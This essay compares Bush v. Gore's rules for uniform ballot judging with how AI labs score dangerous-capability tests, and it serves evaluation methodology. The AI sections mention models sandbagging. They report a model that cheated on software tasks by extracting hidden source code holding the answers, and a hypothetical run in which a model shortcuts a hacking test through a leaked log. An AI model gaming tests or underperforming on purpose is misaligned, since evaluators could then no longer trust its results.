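# Bush v. Gore and AI safety testing: whether labs need uniform, pre-specified rules for judging dangerous capabilities

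## Unclear ballots and unclear AI test results

In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ended a hand recount of presidential ballots in Florida. Officials in different counties had been judging the same kinds of badly punched ballots by different rules, and the Court held that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny people the equal protection of the laws. Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem. Before they release a model, they test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for instance by building a biological weapon. Some results are neither a clear pass nor a clear failure, and the companies and outside testers who judge them have no common rule. Whether they need one is an open question, and Florida's recount offers a well-documented case for comparison.

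### Florida in November 2000

In the presidential election of November 7, 2000, whoever won Florida would receive all 25 of its electoral votes, enough to decide the national contest between George W. Bush, the Republican, and Al Gore, the Democrat. The first count gave Bush 2,909,135 votes and Gore 2,907,351, a lead of 1,784, or about 0.03 percent of almost six million ballots. Florida law required an automatic machine recount when the margin was below half of one percent, and that recount cut Bush's lead to 327.

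A machine recount runs the ballots through the machines again, which does little to settle what a voter meant on a ballot the machines cannot read. Florida had many such ballots. Each of the state's 67 counties chose its own voting system from an approved list. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, in *Voting Irregularities in Florida During the 2000 Presidential Election*, counted five systems in use, with punch cards in 24 counties. A punch-card voter pushes a stylus through a card at the spot assigned to a candidate. This should knock out a small piece of card, the chad, leaving a hole that a machine at a central counting station later detects. Counties with centrally counted punch cards had an average spoilage rate of 3.93 percent. The average was 0.83 percent where voters fed a paper form into an optical scanner at the polling place, which could return a faulty ballot for correction.

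Often the chad did not fall. It could hang by one corner, swing by two, or stay attached at all four with only a dent in the middle (a "dimpled" chad). The University of Washington Information School's *Palm Beach County 'Butterfly' Ballot, 2000* lists six varieties of bad chad. The varieties differ in how strongly they indicate a vote. A chad hanging by one corner is hard to explain except as a vote. A dent may come from a voter who pressed too lightly, or from one who rested the stylus on a name and then decided not to vote for it.

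Officials sorted the ballots that the machines could not count into undervotes, on which the machine read no vote for an office, and overvotes, on which it read more than one. Neither category shows what the voter wanted. Some people skip the presidential race on purpose, so an undervote can be intentional. Overvotes came largely from confusion, and lawyers on Gore's side put the number statewide at up to 110,000. In Palm Beach County the ballot listed candidates on two facing pages with a single column of holes between them, and more than 19,000 voters punched two holes for president. Duval County spread the candidates over two pages, printed a sample ballot telling people to vote on every page, and had 21,796 overvotes.

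County canvassing boards interpreted such ballots. Each board consisted of the county's supervisor of elections, a county court judge and the chair of the county commission. The Florida Supreme Court set out the procedure in *Palm Beach County Canvassing Board v. Harris*, decided on November 21. A candidate could ask a board for a manual recount, and a board that agreed would begin with a sample of at least three precincts and one percent of the votes. If the sample showed an error that could affect the outcome, the board could count every ballot in the county by hand. Teams of at least two voters, from different parties where possible, counted the ballots and gave the board any they could not read.

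Gore asked for manual recounts in Volusia, Palm Beach, Broward and Miami-Dade. He gained a net four votes in Broward's one-percent sample and nineteen in four Palm Beach precincts. The gains were small, but with Bush ahead by 327 votes, they were enough for several boards to order full counts. Newspapers everywhere ran front-page photographs of officials studying ballots through magnifying glasses, according to the University of Washington's *Documents that changed the world* (2016).

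The boards' only instruction came from the Florida statute. They could not reject a vote "if there is a clear indication of the intent of the voter", and they had to discard a vote if they could not discern the voter's intent. Legislators had not specified which marks counted as a clear indication. One board could require a chad with at least two loose corners, another could accept any dent, and a third could accept a dent only if the voter had also dented the card in other races. All three could honestly say they were looking for the voter's intent. The counties did settle on different rules.

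On November 26 state officials certified Bush as the winner by 537 votes, and Gore went to court. On December 8 the Florida Supreme Court, in *Gore v. Harris*, ordered a hand count of about 9,000 Miami-Dade undervotes and of the undervotes in every other county that had not yet examined them by hand. The judges repeated the "clear indication" standard but did not say how to apply it to a dent. With so small a margin and many thousands of unread cards, how counters treated dents could conceivably have decided the presidency. The US Supreme Court halted the count the next day and ended it on December 12.

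### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. The evaluator, which runs and judges the test, may be the developer, a government institute or an outside firm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the usual practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

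Testing for dangerous capabilities begins with threat modelling, in which developers and outside specialists work out how a disaster might happen. They concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could carry out AI research by themselves. For each, they write scenarios that describe who the attacker is, what that person already knows, and which step currently stops them.

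A developer uses the scenarios to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says stronger safeguards are required. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. The developer publishes its thresholds, tests and planned safeguards in a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks published in 2025 and found that companies' implementation of them can be mixed.

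Evaluators can't test a threshold of that kind directly, because no one will let a novice build a weapon, so they use stand-ins. The cheapest is to compare the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A more searching test checks whether the model can remove a single bottleneck, for example by supplying the laboratory skill that most would-be attackers lack. The most expensive test simulates a large part of the attack. Novices attempt a harmless version of the steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluator measures how much more often those with help succeed.

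A model does not show its full ability unprompted, so evaluators try to draw it out with prompts, tools, extra training or a larger computing budget. This is called elicitation. Poor elicitation produces a low score that can be mistaken for evidence of safety. The same can happen when a model refuses to answer a dangerous question that it could answer, or when it deliberately underperforms, which is called "sandbagging". In most long tasks, the evaluator also places the model inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, a memory and the chance to retry. A score therefore measures how a model performs in a particular harness after a particular amount of elicitation.

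Then someone has to score the runs. An answer key is enough for a multiple-choice quiz, but for a task that takes hours and can be completed in many ways, the evaluator needs a judging rule, which states how to count a given piece of evidence, for example as a pass or a failure.

Finally, the developer makes a decision by weighing the scores and expert opinion against its threshold. Some frameworks list the safeguards required once a model reaches the threshold. Others call for a second assessment, which covers the risk that remains after safeguards. Outside evaluators may stop before making this decision. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to examine it. METR was collecting evidence on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not set out to verify compliance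 with any particular Anthropic threshold.

Capability also differs from propensity. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses "safety eval" for a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to a test of specific capabilities. A threshold for dangerous capabilities concerns what a model can do, even if it rarely does it.

### A result that could count either way

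In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. The evaluator builds a simulated network, hides a file in it, and gives the model ten attempts to fetch the file. The developer will treat a success rate of at least 30 percent as a sign that the model has crossed the threshold.

The model fails in six attempts. In two, it breaks in and takes the file as the designers intended. In one, it gets stuck and finishes after a member of staff tells it which machine to look at. In the last, it finds a copy of the file in a log left behind by the testing software, so it never breaks in.

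| Judging rule | Successes | Rate | At or over 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two clean runs are successes | 2 of 10 | 20% | No |
| Drop the hinted run and the shortcut run | 2 of 8 | 25% | No |
| The hinted run is a success, the shortcut a failure | 3 of 10 | 30% | Yes |
| Any run that ends with the file is a success | 4 of 10 | 40% | Yes |

Every row is defensible. The hint may have supplied the one piece of expertise that the threat model assumes an attacker lacks, in which case the run is weak evidence about the model. Or it may have been something any attacker could look up. There is a strong case for counting the shortcut as a failure, since no real company keeps the testing software's log, but real networks are full of carelessly stored files, and noticing one is part of an intruder's skill.

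Even the two clean runs are open to argument, because the 30 percent threshold is itself a choice. If a model succeeds one time in five, an attacker who can try as often as he likes has about an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. If the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, the relevant chance is one in five.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what the researchers actually measured and what claims that measurement supports. In the invented case, the evaluator measured how often a file was transferred, but the claim is about breaking into defended networks, so the judging rule has to connect the two.

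AI evaluators do get unclear results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and caught it cheating, by METR's definition, more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, R&D World reported.

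### The question, and why the answer matters

A judging rule is uniform if all evaluators apply it, and pre-specified if it is fixed before the results are known. A rule can be one without being the other. A developer that decides in advance to count shortcuts as failures, and keeps to that decision, has a pre-specified rule even if its rival counts them as successes. If evaluators met after a surprising result and agreed on how to treat it, their rule would be uniform but not pre-specified. Florida's rules were neither, because counties differed from one another and Palm Beach changed its rule in the middle of the count.

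Even if developers agreed on a judging rule, they would still have to set thresholds. Two developers could score the ten attempts identically and disagree about whether 30 percent is too much.

The scores help developers decide which safeguards a model gets and whether to release it. If an evaluator wrongly scores a result as a failure, the developer may release a dangerous model without the protections its own framework requires. The opposite error can lead the developer to delay a useful product, or to restrict it so heavily that biologists and network defenders cannot use it for legitimate work. The first mistake is usually worse, and it may be impossible to undo if the developer has released the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy.

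Inconsistent judgments do damage even when each one is defensible. Two equally capable models can end up with different safeguards, and a person with bad intentions needs only the less guarded one. Regulators and customers who compare two reports may mistake a difference in scoring for a difference in danger. A developer with a launch date, like a canvassing board member with a party affiliation, may unknowingly lean toward the convenient reading of an unclear case, and a rule chosen after the results are in leaves the most room for that bias. More people are also making these judgments. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

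If a common rule is bad, every evaluator makes the same mistake, and nobody is using a different method that might expose it. Evaluators who fix their rule in advance also have to guess what a model will do, and the log file in the invented case is the kind of thing nobody thinks of beforehand.

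## What the Supreme Court required, and what the dissenters answered

### How the nine justices divided

The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case one day after hearing argument. Five justices (Chief Justice William Rehnquist, Sandra Day O'Connor, Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas) joined an unsigned opinion. They found that the recount violated equal protection, and they ended it because, in their view, Florida had no time left to organize a lawful one. John Paul Stevens, David Souter, Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer each wrote a dissent.

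The majority claimed that seven justices saw constitutional problems "that demand a remedy" and disagreed only about the remedy. That count included two justices outside the majority, Souter and Breyer, so the claim depends on what those two wrote.

Although he dissented, Souter found merit in Bush's complaint that counties were applying different rules to identical ballots. He could conceive of no legitimate state interest that the differences served, and he wrote that they appeared "wholly arbitrary".

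Breyer's position is harder to classify. He saw three equal protection arguments in the majority opinion and rejected two of them. He thought the third, that the counters had no uniform and specific standard, did raise a question of fundamental fairness. In the version of his dissent that the U.S. Supreme Court first released, he wrote that basic principles of fairness "may well have counseled" a uniform standard. The final printed text has "should have counseled" instead. Even the stronger wording is not a finding that Florida violated the Constitution, and Breyer limited it to "these very special circumstances". He joined both Souter's dissent, which accepted the equal protection claim, and Stevens's, which rejected it.

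Six justices therefore accepted the claim, and a seventh thought fairness called for a uniform standard. Stevens and Ginsburg did not join the passages in which Souter and Breyer took those positions. All four dissenters would have let Florida continue counting.

### What the majority found in the counting rooms

The majority relied largely on trial testimony. A monitor in Miami-Dade had watched the three members of the county's canvassing board apply different standards for what counted as a legal vote. Palm Beach began with a 1990 guideline that ruled out any completely attached chad. The board then switched to counting any chad that let light through, went back to the 1990 guideline, and abandoned fixed rules, until a court ordered it to treat dimpled chads as legal.

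The American Presidency Project's *Supreme Court Oral Arguments* (2000), a transcript of the December 11 hearing, contains two accounts of Palm Beach's changes. Theodore Olson, who argued for Bush, told the justices that the board had loosened its rule because the strict one was not producing enough new votes. David Boies, who argued for Gore, described testimony from the board's chairman, Judge Charles Burton, that members had looked at the whole card. If a voter had punched cleanly in many other races, they ignored a dent in the presidential race, since that voter evidently knew how to push a chad out. If the card had dents in every race and no holes, they counted the dent as a vote. The rule was specific and had a good reason behind it, but the board had not started with it.

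Broward used a more forgiving standard than Palm Beach and found almost three times as many new votes, which the majority called markedly disproportionate to the difference in population. The figure suggests that the standard mattered but does not isolate its effect, because the two boards were examining different cards and population is a poor substitute for the number of cards the machines had failed to read. Boies told the justices that the trial judge had made no finding of different standards in Palm Beach and Miami-Dade. Earlier in the hearing, Souter had said that the Court could not send the case back for more fact-finding and would have to assume that standards might vary between counties. The evidence that rules differed was still much better than the evidence of how many votes those differences affected.

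Counties also differed in which ballots they examined. Broward, Palm Beach and Miami-Dade had included all ballots in their hand counts, but the Florida Supreme Court's order for the remaining counties covered only undervotes. That order allowed officials to recover the vote of someone who had failed to punch through the card, but not of someone who had punched a candidate's hole and also written in that candidate's name, because the machine had read two votes. Breyer took this example from Bush's brief, but he noted in his dissent that Bush had presented no evidence that a hand count of overvotes would turn up more legal votes. Miami-Dade had also stopped partway through its recount, and the Florida judges ordered the state to include the partial result, a net gain of 168 votes for Gore.

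Finally, the majority criticized how the count was staffed. The Florida order did not specify who would count the ballots, so the boards had to assemble teams of judges from various circuits who had no training in handling or interpreting them. Observers could not object during the recount.

### Four demands

The majority wrote that a lawful recount would need adequate statewide standards for what counts as a legal vote, adopted after an opportunity for argument, along with practicable procedures for applying them and orderly judicial review of disputes. That sentence is the closest the majority came to setting out a numbered test. Read alongside the findings of fact, it yields four demands, and a recount could meet some of them while failing others.

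The majority required a rule specific enough to apply. They accepted voter intent as a starting principle, calling it "unobjectionable as an abstract proposition", but objected that a counter could not use it to decide how to treat a dented card.

The rule also has to be the same everywhere, at least for the same kind of ballot. One justice asked Olson how a single standard could work when counties used so many different ballots. (The American Presidency Project attributes the question to O'Connor, PBS NewsHour to Ginsburg.) Olson replied that "similarly situated ballots" should be evaluated by comparable standards. Punch cards would need one rule and pencil-marked forms another, each applied in every county that used that kind of ballot. Souter asked for much the same thing when he objected that identical ballots from identical brands of machines were treated differently.

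The third requirement is that the rule not change during the count. If every county in Florida had adopted each of Palm Beach's changes on the day Palm Beach made it, all the counties would always have used the same rule, but a dented card examined early could still have been treated differently from an identical card examined late.

Last, there has to be an orderly way to settle disputes. Even under a detailed rule, two honest people can disagree about whether light is showing through a chad.

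Nothing in this list required Florida to fix its rule before the election. The majority wrote as if a statewide standard adopted in December could have sufficed if there had been time, although by then everyone knew who was ahead and could guess whom a generous rule would help. Such a standard would have been specified before the hand count but after the vote.

Scalia, one of the five justices, went further and argued for settling the rule before the count. When the U.S. Supreme Court halted the recount on December 9, he wrote separately that "Count first, and rule upon legality afterwards" was no recipe for results that the public would accept. He added that handling punch cards damages them, so a count under the wrong rule could make a later count under the right one less accurate.

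Rehnquist, joined by Scalia and Thomas, wrote a concurrence based on Article II of the Constitution, under which each state appoints its presidential electors in the manner its legislature directs. He thought the Florida judges had departed from the election law in place on November 7. The voting instructions had told voters to check that their choices were cleanly punched and that no chips were left hanging. He saw no basis in the statutes for counting cards that voters had marked improperly, and thought it absurd to call a machine's failure to read such a card a tabulation error.

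The Florida judges could not easily satisfy both the equal protection argument and Rehnquist's argument. If they left "intent of the voter" undefined, counties would apply it unequally, but if they defined it in December, they risked making new law after the election. Breyer suspected they had not been more specific because they feared being accused of making new law. The legislature could have avoided both problems by writing the rule before November 7.

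### Why the majority thought a rule was practicable

The majority accepted that judges and juries decide what people intended all the time, usually without a detailed rule, and that a general command to find intent sometimes cannot be refined much further. They thought ballots were different because the person judging them "confronts a thing, not a person". The counter interprets marks or holes in a piece of card rather than deciding whether a witness is lying. The same few kinds of mark recur, so someone can write down in advance how to treat each kind.

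Kennedy and Souter had pressed the point at the hearing. When Boies said that different people could read a voter's intent differently, Kennedy answered that "you're looking at a piece of paper", and that courts in other states had said whether to count a chad hanging by one corner or by two. Boies compared the counters to juries, which also differ. Souter replied that people tolerate differences between juries because a trial contains detail that no objective rule can capture, whereas the cards he was asking about had only a dent or a hanging chad to consider.

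This is a good argument that someone could write a rule, but it does not help decide what the rule should be, which the lawyers found difficult. Souter asked Boies what he would tell the Florida courts, and Boies called it "a very hard question" before recommending the standard in Texas law. Olson said that at a minimum the voter should have penetrated the card, and that drafting the full standard was a job for a legislature. Joseph Klock, the lawyer for Florida's secretary of state, would also have required voters to punch the chad through, but he conceded that a card with only dents in every race might need different treatment. O'Connor asked why the standard should not simply be the instructions given to voters. Boies answered that Florida's courts had counted votes with a discernible intent since 1917, even when the voter had not followed the instructions.

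The majority did not choose among these. Breyer wrote that he did not need to decide whether the Constitution limited the content of a uniform standard. The four demands therefore address consistency much more than accuracy. A statewide rule that threw out every card with an attached chad would have met them, even though it would have discarded many real votes. So would a statewide rule that counted every dent, including those voters had never meant as votes.

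A written rule also doesn't remove all judgment. Boies pointed out that the Texas law gives specific definitions and then ends with a provision for anything else that clearly shows what the voter wanted. Souter thought such provisions existed for the occasional card with some sign that contradicts the general rule. That is plausible, but someone still has to decide which cards those are.

A more fundamental objection is that identical marks may mean different things. In the lecture *Bush, Gore, Florida, and the Constitution*, Yale constitutional scholar Amar (2009) argued that a strict rule against counting dents as votes might have been sensible in 1990 and wrong ten years later, because loose chads could have built up inside the aging machines and made the cards harder to punch. Dents might also deserve more credit in precincts where long lines had hurried people, or where many voters were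 frail or could not read the English instructions. On this view, a county that changed its rule, or used a different one from its neighbor, might have been following the evidence.

Amar is right that ballots with the same physical marks don't always reflect the same intent. But a state could write those adjustments into a common rule, for instance by giving dents more weight where the machines had failed to read an unusually large share of cards. This would require precinct-level data, which he expected the recount to produce. Without a common rule, each board could find local reasons for the result it preferred.

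### The limits of the ruling

The majority kept their holding narrow. They limited their consideration "to the present circumstances", because equal protection in elections generally "presents many complexities". They said they were not deciding whether local bodies, using their own expertise, could develop different systems for running elections. In this case, "a state court with the power to assure uniformity" had ordered a statewide recount with minimal safeguards.

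Counties could still buy different voting machines, even though some record votes better than others. Souter explained that a state might allow this because a county may have less money to spend or may want to try something new. He could think of no comparable reason to count a dent as a vote in one place but not in another when the dent and the kind of card were the same.

The limit also makes the duty depend on someone being in charge. One court had authority over everyone recounting votes in Florida and could have given them all the same instructions. The majority did not consider people who judge similar evidence with no shared authority over them, which is roughly the position of AI evaluators. Later courts had to decide how far the ruling applied beyond court-ordered recounts.

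Amar called the limitation "absurdly ad hoc". He argued that supervision by a statewide judge was, if anything, a reason for less suspicion, because cheating is less likely when judges and the rest of the world are watching, and a statewide court can even out local differences. He also thought that without the limitation, the principle would make virtually every election in the country's history unconstitutional. American election officials had long judged whether a voter's X was close enough to the box, and their good-faith judgments had always differed slightly from one precinct to the next.

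Part of the limit has a reasonable basis. An authority that could make treatment uniform with one instruction, and does not, bears more responsibility for the result than 67 counties that made separate choices years earlier. But that affects only who is to blame, and a voter whose ballot isn't counted is no better off if the cause was an old machine rather than a judge's vague order.

### Stevens's reply

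Stevens, whose dissent Ginsburg and Breyer joined, denied that the lack of detail violated the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court had struck down systems that gave some citizens' votes more weight than others', he wrote, but had never before questioned a state's substantive standard for deciding what a legal vote is. Florida's standard was also ordinary. Most states told officials either to look for the voter's intent or to count a ballot unless they could not determine the voter's choice.

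He then compared the "intent of the voter" standard with "beyond a reasonable doubt," which jurors apply every day in criminal trials. He saw no reason to think that the voter-intent standard gave canvassing boards less guidance or would lead to less uniform results. The Constitution does not require a trial judge to define reasonable doubt. If jurors can use so general a phrase to decide whether to convict someone, it is hard to see why a similar one should be too vague for counting votes.

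The majority's distinction between a thing and a person is the best answer to the comparison with juries. Each trial presents its own evidence, while the same four or five kinds of damaged chad recurred on thousands of cards, so a detailed rule would have helped far more in Florida's recount than in a jury trial. The comparison is stronger for the cards that Palm Beach read as a whole, because board members had to weigh a dent against everything else the voter had done on the card.

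Stevens conceded that different working rules in counties with similar equipment "may raise serious concerns". But he argued that having a single impartial magistrate rule on all objections at the end would reduce those concerns, if not eliminate them. He quoted Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had written that the machinery of government needs "a little play in its joints".

One judge probably could not have made the count consistent under the Florida order as it stood. He would have seen only the disputed ballots. Scalia pointed out at the hearing that the order also required the judge to accept the certified totals from Broward, whose board had treated dents more generously than Palm Beach's. Rehnquist asked whether one person could review the disputed ballots in the time available. Boies believed so, but he also said it would be constitutional for the judge to accept counts made under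 different standards, as long as each county had purported to follow voter intent. Souter told him that, in that case, having one judge at the end of the process "really is not an answer". Stevens's safeguard works if the judge applies a single standard to every disputed ballot, but nobody had ordered him to do that.

The last part of the dissenters' reply concerned voting machines. In counties with punch cards, 3.92 percent of ballots registered no valid vote for president, compared with 1.43 percent for optical scanning. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights gives a lower optical-scan figure, 0.83 percent, because it leaves out the 16 counties that scanned ballots centrally. Stevens put the gap at about 250 extra lost votes for every 10,000 cast. Floridians cast roughly 3.7 million ballots on punch-card systems, so matching the optical-scan rate would have meant about 93,000 fewer ballots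 without a valid presidential vote, compared with Bush's certified lead of 537 votes.

The equipment did not cause all of that gap, since counties also differed in their voters and ballot layouts, but the comparison still seriously weakens the majority's position. Stevens argued that if the Constitution allows counties to choose machines that lose votes at such different rates, it is strange for it to forbid much smaller differences in how people read the ballots on which those machines found no vote. Boies had made the same argument at the hearing. Breyer added that the recount would have reduced the inequality, because most of the votes that hand counters could recover were in punch-card counties. He cited a newspaper report that 1.53 percent of ballots in 15 such counties registered no presidential vote, compared with 0.3 percent in 30 counties with optical scanners.

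Souter's point about justification is a partial reply. A state can give reasons for letting counties choose their equipment, but Florida had none for letting them use different standards to decide whether a dented chad counted as a vote. This explains why the smaller inequality might be unlawful even if the larger one is lawful. It does not show that ending the recount treated Florida's voters more equally. Ginsburg could not agree that a flawed recount would be any less fair or precise than the certified result it was meant to correct.

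### Sending the case back

Souter and Breyer wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to return the case to Florida with instructions. Souter would have told the state's courts to establish uniform standards for each type of disputed ballot and to apply them within and among counties. He estimated that about 60,000 undervotes were at stake. A dissenting Florida judge had mentioned 170,000 uncounted ballots, but that number included overvotes. Souter said that counting the undervotes by December 18, when the electors were to vote, would be "a tall order", but he saw no justification for refusing to let the state try.

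Breyer's version was more thorough. He would have let the Florida Supreme Court require a count of all undervotes under a single standard, including those in Broward, Volusia, Palm Beach and Miami-Dade, whether or not those counties had already recounted them. A standard for future counting alone would have left the result inconsistent, because it would still have included totals reached under the old rules.

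The majority rejected any further counting because the federal "safe harbor" deadline was December 12, 2000, the day of the decision. Under the safe harbor law, Congress must treat a state's choice of electors as conclusive if the state has settled all disputes at least six days before the electors meet, using laws enacted before the election. The Florida Supreme Court had said that the state's legislature intended to benefit from this law, so the majority concluded that a recount running to December 18 would violate Florida's election code.

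All four dissenters disagreed. Souter noted that a state that misses the date loses only the protection. Stevens cited Hawaii, where a recount after the 1960 election ran past the deadline and Congress still accepted electors whom the governor had certified on January 4, 1961. Ginsburg pointed out that time was short partly because the Court had stopped the count three days earlier. She called the conclusion that Florida could not finish a proper recount an "untested prophecy".

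Legal scholars have found the remedy harder to defend than the demand for uniform rules. Amar quotes the law professor Bruce Ackerman, who called it "sheer willfulness" to demand equal protection and then prevent Florida from providing it. Some of the ruling's defenders preferred other grounds. Richard Epstein supported the outcome on Article II grounds and said he did not rely on equal protection.

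Stopping the count also left unequal judgments in the result. Broward and Volusia had finished their hand counts in time for the November 26 certification, so Bush's winning margin reflected the dented cards Broward had accepted under its looser rule.

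## How election law used the ruling afterwards

Congress addressed Florida's problem in the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which required each state to adopt uniform standards defining what counts as a vote on each type of voting system it uses. A state may write one definition for scanned paper ballots and another for touch screens, but all its counties with scanners must use the same one. Olson had asked for much the same thing at the hearing in 2000.

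The Act does not require states to agree with one another, so officials in one state may count a mark that officials in another would reject. The Act covers federal elections, but law professor Morley notes in *Bush v. Gore's Uniformity Principle and the Equal Protection Right to Vote* that states usually apply federal election requirements to their own contests too, because running two systems is costly and can confuse voters.

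### Florida's written rule

Florida's legislature kept the principle that officials should count a vote if the ballot clearly shows the voter's choice, but it ordered the state's election department to define what that means for each voting system. It also prohibited catch-all clauses like the one at the end of the Texas law that Boies had recommended. The department's rule gives examples of voters' errors and how officials should treat them.

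In 2018 a close U.S. Senate race forced Florida into another manual recount, and the Democrats' Senate campaign committee challenged the state's rule for judging voter intent in federal court. The district court held that the standards had to be uniform "so that votes have an equal chance of being counted", and found that Florida's were. The ruling shows that the written rule was specific enough, but not how often two counties would agree about the same ballot. Measuring that would require giving both counties the same ballots.

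That year the same court objected to how Florida checked signatures on mail ballots. Officials compared each signature with the one on file, and counties had their own ways of doing it. The court called this discretion "problematic", and a divided appeals panel described the result as "a crazy quilt of enforcement". Morley doubts that a written rule would help. A rule for punch cards had looked practicable because they had only a few recurring kinds of mark. Signatures vary so much that officials who had to match each one to an example in a guide could disagree about which example was closest. Most courts have upheld signature checks that leave the details to officials.

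### The Minnesota Senate recount

The later election most like Florida's was Minnesota's 2008 U.S. Senate race between Norm Coleman, the Republican incumbent, and Al Franken, a Democrat. The margin was so small that the state recounted every ballot by hand. The first two rows below come from the Minnesota Secretary of State's *2008 General Election Results*, and the last comes from the Minnesota Supreme Court. The court put Coleman's initial lead at 206 rather than 215.

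| Stage | Coleman | Franken | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statewide totals, November 18 | 1,211,590 | 1,211,375 | Coleman by 215 |
| Hand recount, leaving out challenged ballots, December 5 | 1,209,240 | 1,209,228 | Coleman by 12 |
| Certified result, January 5 | 1,212,206 | 1,212,431 | Franken by 225 |

Minnesota's counters had specific rules written before the election, which Florida's had lacked. One of them, in state law, was to count votes even when the voter mixed two kinds of mark. MPR News' *Secretary of State makes challenged ballots public* (2008) shows a ballot that Coleman's campaign challenged because the voter had sometimes written an X and sometimes filled in the oval as well. Franken's campaign used another rule, on marks that identify the voter, to challenge a signed ballot that appears in the quiz *Challenged ballots* (Tibbetts and Mullis, 2008).

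In Minnesota, local officials counted the ballots, and either campaign could challenge their decisions. A single State Canvassing Board, made up of the secretary of state and four judges, ruled on the challenges. This gave the state the orderly way of settling disputes that the majority in Bush v. Gore had demanded.

The campaigns challenged more than 6,600 ballots, then withdrew most of the challenges. *The election, part 4* (MPR News, 2009) reports that the board deliberated over fewer than 1,000 and finished in a few days. Someone remarked of one ballot that the voter probably "didn't mean it, but the rules are the rules". Another voter had written "flying spaghetti monster" all over the ballot but had correctly filled in the oval for Franken, so the board gave Franken the vote.

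This is encouraging evidence for fixed rules, because a campaign that can predict how the board will rule has little reason to press a hopeless challenge. But the number of withdrawals overstates the effect, because both campaigns had tacitly conceded that some of their challenges were frivolous and would probably have dropped many of those under a vaguer standard too.

The written rules also had a gap. When a ballot is too damaged for the machine, officials copy the vote onto a duplicate. In some places the recount turned up damaged originals without matching labeled duplicates, and Coleman's side argued that officials were counting some votes twice. Franken's side answered that nobody could assume the missing duplicates existed. According to a court opinion published by FindLaw, on December 19, three days after it began ruling on challenges, the board adopted a resolution rejecting every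 challenge over duplicates that did not concern voter intent or identifying marks. This rule was uniform, but the board adopted it during the count, and Coleman disputed it in court.

### Minnesota's absentee ballots

The counties were less consistent about absentee ballots. Local officials accepted or rejected each one based on what was written on its return envelope. During the recount, officials and the two campaigns reviewed the rejected envelopes and agreed that some ballots had been improperly rejected. On January 3 the secretary of state's office opened and counted 933 of these ballots, more than four times Franken's certified margin.

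Coleman sued to have more of the rejected ballots counted. He argued that some counties had accepted ballots with a technical defect, such as a witness who was not a registered voter, while others had rejected ballots with the same defect. During the dispute, the Heritage Foundation said in *Ensuring "Equal Treatment" in the Minnesota Recount* that he would have a viable federal case under *Bush v. Gore*.

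The Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against Coleman on June 30, 2009. It relied mainly on *Snowden v. Hughes*, a 1944 decision under which officials who apply a state law unevenly violate equal protection only if they mean to discriminate. Coleman had offered no evidence that they did. The court also gave three reasons why *Bush v. Gore* did not help him. Minnesota's statute set clear standards for absentee ballots, whereas Florida had told its counters only to look for the voter's intent. The differences between Minnesota counties came from their staff, equipment and procedures. And Florida's counters examined the ballots themselves, while Minnesota's officials saw only envelopes and could not tell which candidate a decision would help.

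Morley considers the decision plainly wrong. The majority in 2000 never found that anyone in Florida had intended to discriminate, so it makes little sense to require someone relying on that ruling to prove intent. A clear statute does not help voters if counties apply it differently. Ohio State University's *Speculations about Equal Protection* similarly argues that local variation caused the constitutional problem in Florida, regardless of what the statute provided. Morley also finds it arbitrary to protect voters from inconsistent readings of a ballot but not of the envelope around it, since either can keep their vote from being counted.

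He is right about intent and the statute, but the envelope argument is stronger than he allows. An official who can't see the vote will find it much harder to favor a candidate, even unconsciously, so the inconsistencies are less likely to produce a partisan advantage. They are still unfair to a voter in a strict county. Coleman did not appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court, which therefore never settled the disagreement.

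MPR News' *The money quotes in the Coleman-Franken decision* (2009) reports that the Minnesota judges also distinguished mistakes by voters from mistakes by officials, whose conduct voters cannot control. The next major dispute centered on voters who had done exactly what officials told them.

### North Carolina and rules changed after the vote

In November 2024, Justice Allison Riggs finished 734 votes ahead of Jefferson Griffin, out of about 5.5 million, in the race for her seat on North Carolina's Supreme Court. Griffin filed hundreds of protests. The largest concerned some 60,000 voters whose registration records lacked an identification number. The state's Supreme Court refused to discard those votes over election officials' mistakes, but it sided with Griffin on two smaller groups of voters.

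One group was overseas voters, many of them in the military, who had not sent a copy of their photo ID. The state election board had exempted them in a published rule that nobody challenged before the election. More than 90 percent of them voted through an online portal that had no way to attach a copy. Months after the election, state judges decided that the law had required ID and gave these voters 30 days to supply it. Griffin had challenged such ballots in at most six of the state's 100 counties, all of which he had lost by significant margins, according to a dissenting state judge. The other group was a few hundred people who had checked a box saying they had never lived in the United States. State judges ordered officials to discard their votes without giving the voters a chance to respond.

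Chief Judge Richard Myers of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina blocked both orders in *Griffin v. North Carolina State Board of Elections* on May 5, 2025. He applied *Bush v. Gore* to the choice of counties. An overseas voter in Guilford County would have to send in ID to keep their vote, while an identical voter in neighboring Randolph County would not. Myers compared this to a hanging chad that counted as a vote in Broward County but not in Palm Beach County.

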